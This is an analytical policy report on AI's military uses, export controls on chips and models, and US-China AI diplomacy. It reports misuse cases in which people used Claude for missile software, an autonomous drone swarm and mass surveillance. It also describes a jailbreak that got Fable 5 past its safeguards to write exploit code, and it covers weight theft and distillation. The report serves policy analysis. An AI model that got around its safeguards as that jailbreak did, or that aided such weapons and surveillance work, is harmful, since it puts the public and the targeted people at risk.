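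There is very little public evidence on whether AI helps nuclear weapons work. None of Anthropic's published cases involves warhead design. A novice with a perfect design would still lack enriched uranium or plutonium. The established nuclear powers already have the material, the experts and decades of secret data, so if AI helps them, it is probably by speeding up simulation and engineering inside laboratories that outsiders never see.

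### Missiles, drones and other conventional weapons

Anthropic has published six cases of work on conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the four that involved weapons development, the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, but as far as Anthropic could establish, none worked for a major state laboratory.

The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket and on longer-range missiles, one with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude in place of software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group test-fired a rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service, but by the time Anthropic banned it, the group had built simulation tools that could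 run without Claude.

In China, a user probably connected with a defence manufacturer had Claude write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, then told it to act as a hostile reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next draft. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a state programme with its own experts, and AI helped by speeding up work on documents and software. In the Russian case, freelancers designed a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. They claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify.

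Anthropic tested AI models' ability to write flight software for a simulated drone and improve it after each of 12 launches. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that the best model, Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80% of launches, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did so in 15%. Across all nine levels of difficulty, with 540 launches per model, Opus 5 scored 20% and Kimi K3 1.6%. No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

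The simulation leaves out much of what makes real weapons hard to build, and Anthropic did not measure uplift directly, which would have required comparing engineers working with and without the models. However, the models had no internet access or human partner, and a real weapons team would have both. The results are good evidence that frontier models can do some of the software work, but they do not show how much a professional team would gain.

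### Intelligence analysis and targeting

The US military has used AI for intelligence analysis since 2017, according to Defense One. In 2026 the intelligence agencies reported that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts, which they called a significant shift in modern warfare. In her testimony, Gabbard did not identify the conflicts or say whether AI had made the targeting more accurate. On some Ukrainian attack drones, according to Anthropic, a human operator selects the target and image recognition software on the drone guides it over the last few hundred metres. This software does not need a frontier model, so a limit on training frontier models would probably not affect these drones.

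Analysts may gain more from frontier models than weapons engineers do, because much of an analyst's work is reading. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to work out which simulated social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case contained 37,000 words, which a human would need about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. In another test, it guessed where 6,000 photographs had been taken, with a median error of 37 kilometres. The best players of GeoGuessr, an online location-guessing game, had a median error of 151 kilometres, but they saw different images and could look around.

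Identifying real people was harder. Anthropic gave six models a week of posts from each of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users and asked where they lived. At least one model reliably placed 135 of them, or 8%, within a kilometre of home, though Anthropic attributed 23 of those successes mostly to luck. Even a low success rate could be useful to a state agency, which may hold data on millions of people and lack the staff to search it. Such an agency could gain a great deal from AI even if it already has many experts.

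People are already trying to use AI for this kind of work. Anthropic found a user linked to Iran who compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces from public sources, including a list of personnel taken from photo captions. In China, a self-described defence intelligence writer with a team of three used Claude to study American microwave weapons and their suppliers, and to draft briefings for senior officials.

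The Malian state seems to have lacked engineers, but a single subscriber, probably a consultant to its intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. It targeted Mali's own people, not a rival power, but the case shows that a state can gain from AI as a novice does, by acquiring an ability it did not have.

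### What only classified sources could show

There is strong public evidence that current models can carry out most of a hacking intrusion, and fairly strong evidence that they save labour for experienced state-linked hacking groups. Only intelligence agencies know how many more targets each of their hackers can now reach. There is also strong evidence that armed forces use AI in targeting, but little public evidence of the results. Military records could show how often AI led to a strike on the wrong target, and whether officers had time to catch the mistake.

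The evidence on conventional weapons is moderate, since groups have used AI on actual weapons projects but none has publicly fielded a weapon that depended on it. Flight-test data or captured hardware might settle whether their AI-written software works. On codebreaking, outsiders can see that models are good at mathematics, but they can't see whether an agency has used one to read a rival's messages. An agency that had done so would hide it as long as possible.

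Evidence that AI helps with biological and chemical weapons is suggestive for novices and weak for state programmes, and there is almost no evidence that it helps with nuclear weapons. In 2024 the Biden administration asked the Energy Department to prepare nuclear tests of AI models. These could help if they compare weapons scientists working with and without a model, but they would only show what AI does for American experts. To find out whether AI has helped a Chinese or Russian weapons laboratory, the United States would need a source inside the laboratory or access to its computers, and it could lose either one by publishing the evidence.

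## Can AI capabilities be controlled as strategic assets?

Governments can control the supply of AI chips fairly well, but they can probably keep a given AI capability from a capable rival for only about a year. This makes AI an awkward fit as a strategic asset, which a state guards because a rival would gain too much by having it. The case for guarding AI assumes that the best AI gives its owner a decisive advantage, that it depends on scarce inputs few countries make, that the owner can keep others from acquiring it, and that the advantage lasts long enough to justify the effort.

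### The comparison with uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the training-data company Scale AI, argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They point out that both take an intricate industrial process to make, and that the amount of compute largely determines what a model can do, just as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb. Because chips are physical objects, officials can also record who owns them, license each sale and visit the buildings where the buyers say they are.

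Model weights belong in the same category as the sensitive information behind weapons of mass destruction. Governments protect such information by vetting personnel and securing networks, because they can't track the number of copies the way they track kilograms of material.

Hendrycks and colleagues would use these controls mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. They rely on the threat of sabotage between superpowers. So their comparison with uranium doesn't imply that the United States can keep AI from China, a harder claim that a policy of staying ahead depends on.

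The comparison between AI compute and uranium is weakest on how much a state needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount hardly changes because it depends on physics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls about sixfold a year. If the uranium requirement fell at the same rate, it would drop from 25 kilograms to about 4 kilograms after one year and 700 grams after two.

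### Would a lead be decisive?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage that AI could bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance. AI might locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike, leaving the rival with no reliable way to hit back.

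Of these, the cyberweapon is closest to a publicly documented capability. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network, but that network simulated a single company, which is far less than a whole country's infrastructure. Finding a rival's submarines would take new sensors as well as better software, and the rival would have time to respond while the sensors were being built.

Bauschard (2026) makes the general objection in *The Race to What?*, although he is responding to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, not to the comparison with uranium. He asks which abilities a country must lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why models should matter so much more than manufacturing, energy, engineers, alliances and logistics.

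Nobody has publicly answered whether AI capabilities can be controlled as strategic assets. A lead that looks small on a general measure can hide a large difference in one ability. OpenAI uses log-perplexity to track how well its models predict text, with lower scores being better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once the score fell below 0.8, and it was not clear beforehand that they would. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest test, but its successors nearly always did. A country one model generation behind may therefore be unable to do something its rival does routinely.

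Such a lead could decide a particular operation, such as a break-in at a ministry that has not yet patched its software. We have no comparable evidence that it would decide a war between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes its strongest claims about AI far beyond human ability, which it expects to speed up all later military innovation. Those claims can't be tested on the models companies sell today.

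### Who makes the chips

The argument for control is stronger for chip making. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced AI chips, and two South Korean companies and an American one make nearly all the fast memory those chips use. A handful of governments acting together can therefore restrict a country's supply, and that country would need many years to build a replacement industry.

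Cost further limits who can build cutting-edge models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars required, three of which have achieved little with the money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Our latest work*.

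Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, runs a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, on its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This figure compares only two sites and does not measure the overall gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to improve substantially by 2030, but export controls constrain its most important ways of scaling up.

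Chips are still far more common in civilian use than enriched uranium. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could shift that capacity to AI. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. No civilian industry uses highly enriched uranium on a similar scale. Chip inspectors would therefore have to track a product that many industries want to buy, rather than a rare material as nuclear inspectors do.

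What inspectors measure also matters. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, so a limit written only in operations per second would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

### Theft and distillation

A rival that can't build a frontier model may be able to steal one. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. They would fit on a portable drive, and a thief could copy them over a connection of 100 megabits a second in about 22 hours. The owner would still have the original and might never notice the theft. Stolen uranium, by contrast, is missing from the owner's stock, and a thief who uses it up has to steal more.

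Because the file is so large, the same theft would take about three months if a developer capped the data leaving its most sensitive machines at one megabit a second.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The repairs are extensive, but they also show how many security issues one of the richest AI companies had. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains, outsiders have only the company's word for the original date, and the company alone decides when the protection is good enough.

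Spies may be able to learn a good deal without stealing a model's weights, since messages between engineers can reveal training methods. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, a workplace chat program, would be enough to spy on the AI projects at most companies. A new model's hacking ability makes it worth stealing and could also help a thief steal it. A government that succeeded would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the rest of the world might learn of it late or never.

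A stolen model still needs chips to run on. An intelligence agency could probably run one copy on a few machines, but it would need a data centre to run thousands of copies to process its intercepted files. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a thief uses a model.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, does not require stealing the other model. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its own R1 model as the teacher to train much smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples. The smaller models became markedly better at mathematics and coding. A competitor could try the same with any model whose answers it can buy.

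The developer can make this harder by hiding the model's reasoning or blocking accounts that send suspiciously many queries. To prevent it entirely, the developer would have to stop selling access, and that income pays for the chips.

Distillation also weakens any rule based on training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of efficiency because the compute in the final training run does not capture everything that went into them. For the same reason, a developer could keep a new model's training run under a treaty's ceiling while copying abilities from a teacher model trained with far more compute than the ceiling allows.

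### How efficiency erodes a compute limit

A rival that steals nothing still gets more out of its chips every year. To measure this, Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests. They related a model's ability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here *k* is how much ability increases with extra compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated *k* at 0.168 from families of models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

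Suppose that two governments ban training runs above 10^26 operations and efficiency keeps improving at that rate.

| Years after signing | Compute needed for an ability that took 10^26 operations at signing | Compute that would have been needed at signing to match a model trained at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
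| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

After two years, an ability that once took all the compute allowed under the ceiling takes less than 3% of it. To keep models at the same level of ability, the governments would have to cut the ceiling to a sixth of its level every year, and each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rule. A rival with 7% of the leader's compute could likewise match the leader's present model in about a year and a half without adding chips, provided it kept up with the best methods.

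The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimated yearly improvement ranged from none to 50-fold, depending on which family of Meta models the researchers used to estimate *k*. With no improvement, the ceiling would hold indefinitely, while at 50-fold, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take 4 × 10^22 after two years. Given that range, negotiators couldn't responsibly write a fixed yearly cut into a treaty and would have to measure what models can do and adjust the ceiling.

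A ceiling on training compute would still slow progress. On the researchers' scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year. On those figures, a perfectly enforced freeze would remove a little under half of each year's progress. It might remove more if it also covered the experiments used to find better methods.

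These estimates weaken the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that compute is the dominant factor in AI performance. The paper cites a correlation of more than 95% between a model's compute and its test scores. But developers improved their methods during the same years that they bought more chips. As Ho and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from each.

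Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that a ceiling of 10^26 training operations would already fail to restrict some frontier models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of how well its models predict text, and was published in response to a similar release by OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. His colleague Sam McCandlish added in a post that these included models that advanced the frontier, as covered in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. A government judging from outside whether a rival had exceeded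 a compute limit could make the same mistake.

The evidence from Anthropic concerns one company, but others see the same pattern. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a comment by an employee of the AI evaluator METR who, writing in a personal capacity, attributed a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to gains in compute efficiency rather than to the absolute amount of compute.

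### How long a lead lasts

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Some public comparisons make the gap look even smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, and China's Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. If the ratings work as they do in chess, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. But people voting on everyday answers may well miss a difference that would matter a great deal in a hacking operation.

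Open-weight models are also close behind the frontier. Stanford HAI found that their gap with closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. But the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. At that pace, a capability moves from a guarded data centre to a home computer within about a year, and export licensing does not cover model weights already published online.

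These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's newly published record includes three, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 notes that the November one scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Outsiders can't distil these models because they can't query them. A government that wanted to preserve a lead could ask developers to hold back more models, but this would forgo sales and the defensive uses that customers would have found.

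Once a model is on sale, the price of matching its performance falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall fastest just after a level of performance first appears, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also differ by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

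This is the cost of running a model, whereas the sixfold figure from Ho and colleagues is for training one. OpenAI makes both o3 and Luna and can refuse to sell either, so a lower price does not by itself give a rival access. But lower costs mean that a rival that has built or stolen a comparable model needs far fewer chips to use it widely. Falling costs therefore weaken chip controls even after a theft, when the controls would otherwise be most useful.

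The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models are getting cheaper as well as smarter. This argument works for contests in which the outcome depends on which side is more capable. For example, if Chinese hackers gain a new ability but American defenders already have a better one, the defenders may stay ahead.

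Chip controls work less well against a danger with a fixed threshold. Someone who needs a certain level of help to make a pathogen doesn't have to match the frontier and can wait until that help is cheap and openly available, although a small group with few chips and little expertise might have to wait longer than a state. Over several years, then, chip controls look better suited to staying ahead of China than to keeping a particular ability from terrorists, which is nearly the opposite of how Hendrycks and colleagues would use them.

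The value of a year's lead in AI depends on how it is used. An intelligence agency can use a new hacking ability immediately, and defenders can use the months of the lead to patch their software. A ten-year missile programme would outlast several such leads. A lead could matter more if AI took over most AI research, because the leader could then use its better model to build the next one sooner, and the gap could widen instead of closing. Governments that expect this have a reason to guard even a lead of a few months.

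### Material and knowledge

Chips, the machines that make them and the data centres that house them resemble a controllable material because they are physical and expensive, and losing the supply affects a country for years. Training methods are harder to control because engineers can take that knowledge to a new employer, and no agreement can remove it once a rival has learned it.

Control over a model's weights depends on whether the developer has published them. A developer can secure weights on its own servers, but a single leak permanently ends their secrecy. Once it publishes them, it can't take them back. Access to a closed model is easier to control than the weights themselves because the developer can cut off a customer in minutes, but it can't retrieve answers that the customer has already used to train another model.

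Rivals that wanted a lasting agreement could set numerical limits on chips and data centres. They would have to accept that the AI capabilities possible within those limits would grow each year, and decide in advance how to lower the limits.

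## What have the United States and China restricted on their own?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips China can buy, and for 18 days in June 2026 it barred foreigners from two American AI models. China has retaliated with limits on rare earths, which are metals used in powerful magnets. It has also kept out many of the chips that the United States was willing to sell. The American controls seem to have held back China's supply of chips much more than the quality of its models.

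The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls American exports by listing which goods, software and technology need a licence and for which destinations. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS turns down nearly every application, while under case-by-case review it may approve a sale with conditions. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Some controls cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Controls can also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as a "deemed export".

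### From chips to model weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the chip controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later with *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and a companion rule. BIS said the controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 BIS added the fast memory that AI chips use. By then the controls were also meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

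In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to model weights through its AI Diffusion Rule, which added weights to the control list. The rule also sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The control on weights never took practical effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

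### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter restricting both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

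The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new model releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

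Anthropic then tested whether other models could produce the exploit demonstration in the jailbreak report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all of them could, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, Chinese hackers could already get anything in Amazon's report from a Chinese model, despite the order. Officials had a larger worry, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath. The government believed that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

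Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines on Mondaq (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence for an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" or user in countries such as China and Russia. By citing the regulation, officials made the espionage risk of a commercial AI model part of a binding order, going further than they had in their public threat assessments.

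Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the military-intelligence concern. But the order covered every foreigner, while the regulation concerns particular countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

### Access as an export

When a foreigner uses a model like Fable 5, the weights stay on the developer's servers and only answers cross the border. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, because the user received no software or technology. The June order treated such access as a "release" that needed a licence. Members of Congress had proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they thought BIS lacked that power.

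The order was also the first export control on specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Earlier controls covered weights or source code. American law defines controlled "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter identified no such item.

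If access to a model counts as an export, compliance is much harder than keeping a file secure. Many companies build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically. A law firm warned in the National Law Review (2026) that a foreign employee could use a restricted model this way without logging in to it. The developer would have to know who was behind each request, including its customers' own customers.

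### How Anthropic got its models back

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not change Fable 5's status. For a few days, some organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the safer Fable 5 stayed offline. That makes sense if officials trusted the chosen users more than the safeguards.

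The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes the letter in which Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard.

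Ten days before the order, the president had set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The export control showed that the government could also compel a developer to cooperate. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). Officials used the control more like a product recall than a way to deny China a lasting advantage. OpenAI soon limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

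### Licensed chips and rented chips

The administration that had shut foreigners out of Fable 5 also allowed sales of fairly advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The next month BIS began reviewing license applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers or reduce American supply. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and importers paid a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

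Washington approved ten Chinese buyers but still barred sales of Nvidia's stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped these shipments, but did not give a reason.

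Export controls applied to shipments, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in South-East Asian data centres, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under scrutiny, operated data centres in Malaysia and spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia's chips in two years. It denies diverting any to China.

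BIS issued a rule on 16 November to restrict renting, and it took effect three days later. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance. That limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule applies worldwide and also covers companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

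That is a small installation by frontier standards. An H200 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At full speed, 750 of them would take more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the training ceiling in the earlier example. The rule therefore also restricts much smaller training runs, as well as inference for Chinese customers.

Data-centre operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over linked sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if an operator starts renting them to Chinese companies. Operators that were doing so before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence to continue. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

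BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned recipients in those countries are exempt if suppliers send BIS monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule can also cover a data centre that serves a third-country company if that company trains models for a Chinese company or supplies them to one. The BIS document containing the rule also removed the specific entry for the weights of America's best models, though the standing rules now cover some models made for Chinese customers because of the chips used to make or run them.

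The legal basis for regulating rented computing power is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing "computational capacity" was not subject to its regulations. BIS had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed.

### China's restrictions

China's greatest leverage is in rare earths, because it dominates their processing. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments soon suspended these measures under a trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that they have extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

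Beijing has also restricted its own companies' chip purchases. In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, roughly 800 times the number that would trigger the new American limit on renting. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing wants its technology companies to use Chinese processors, but the companies seem less keen, since they were hurrying to reserve capacity in foreign data centres before the November rule arrived.

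In 2020 China added personalised recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

On 17 November China's foreign ministry called the new American rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

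### Have the controls slowed the other side?

The controls have probably slowed China's chip industry. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He is not a neutral source, because his department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS (2026). But Epoch AI's finding about the constraints on Huawei supports the same conclusion.

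Chinese models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. Finke estimated the gap between models at around seven months, and Amodei put it at six to 12. More efficient training could account for some of the difference. Ho and colleagues' very uncertain estimate is that training efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a third of its rival's compute but equally good methods would trail by about seven months.

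A gap of months is also a poor test of what tight controls could do, because until November Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, while licensed sales to China had been less than $10 billion a year. The forecast presumably includes some lost sales to customers with no Chinese connection, but it suggests that renting mattered far more than licensed buying. Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips.

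Beijing has refused the H200s, so some of China's chip shortage is now its own choice, and a slowdown in Chinese AI would not be due entirely to American controls. A national shortage also may not reach the users that worry Washington most, because a government can give its weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies first claim on scarce chips and make commercial developers wait.

China's measures have probably slowed American AI very little. The two governments suspended the rare-earth controls within weeks, and Nvidia lost only a small part of its sales when China refused its H200 chips. The threat of renewed rare-earth controls matters more, as the trade truce showed.

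### Bargaining with controls

Under the 2025 truce, the United States and China each suspended a restriction in exchange for the other doing the same. This is evidence that governments can use export controls as something to trade. But the restrictions they suspended were recent, and neither government agreed to limit its AI in return.

Chip controls may also lose their bargaining value quickly. Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced, but by then China might not want them. The H200 was likewise a weak offer because Beijing preferred to build up its own industry.

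The controls cause friction in talks about AI. Beijing complained about them at the two governments' AI talks in 2024, and a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, suggests that the dispute may affect the first meeting of the new AI dialogue. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal. In her view, Beijing saw an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to. Bessent had publicly complained that Lutnick's department was too slow to restrict chips.

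Still, three days after BIS issued the rule, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement didn't require either country to give up chips, so it is little evidence of whether they could agree on limits that would reduce their computing power.

A president can trade away an agency's rule more easily than a law. Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 with a letter. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects such limits to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. If Congress passed the bill, a president who wanted to lift those restrictions in exchange for Chinese limits on AI might also have to persuade Congress.

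## What have Washington, Beijing and Moscow agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says their leaders also agreed in November 2026 not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own, but the written statements from their meeting contain no such pledge. Russia has joined only a three-power declaration on nuclear risks. None of these steps limits the use of AI to design weapons or collect intelligence.

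### From Woodside to Lima, 2023 and 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House account, they affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems". They also agreed to reopen high-level contacts between their armed forces, which China had cut off in 2022.

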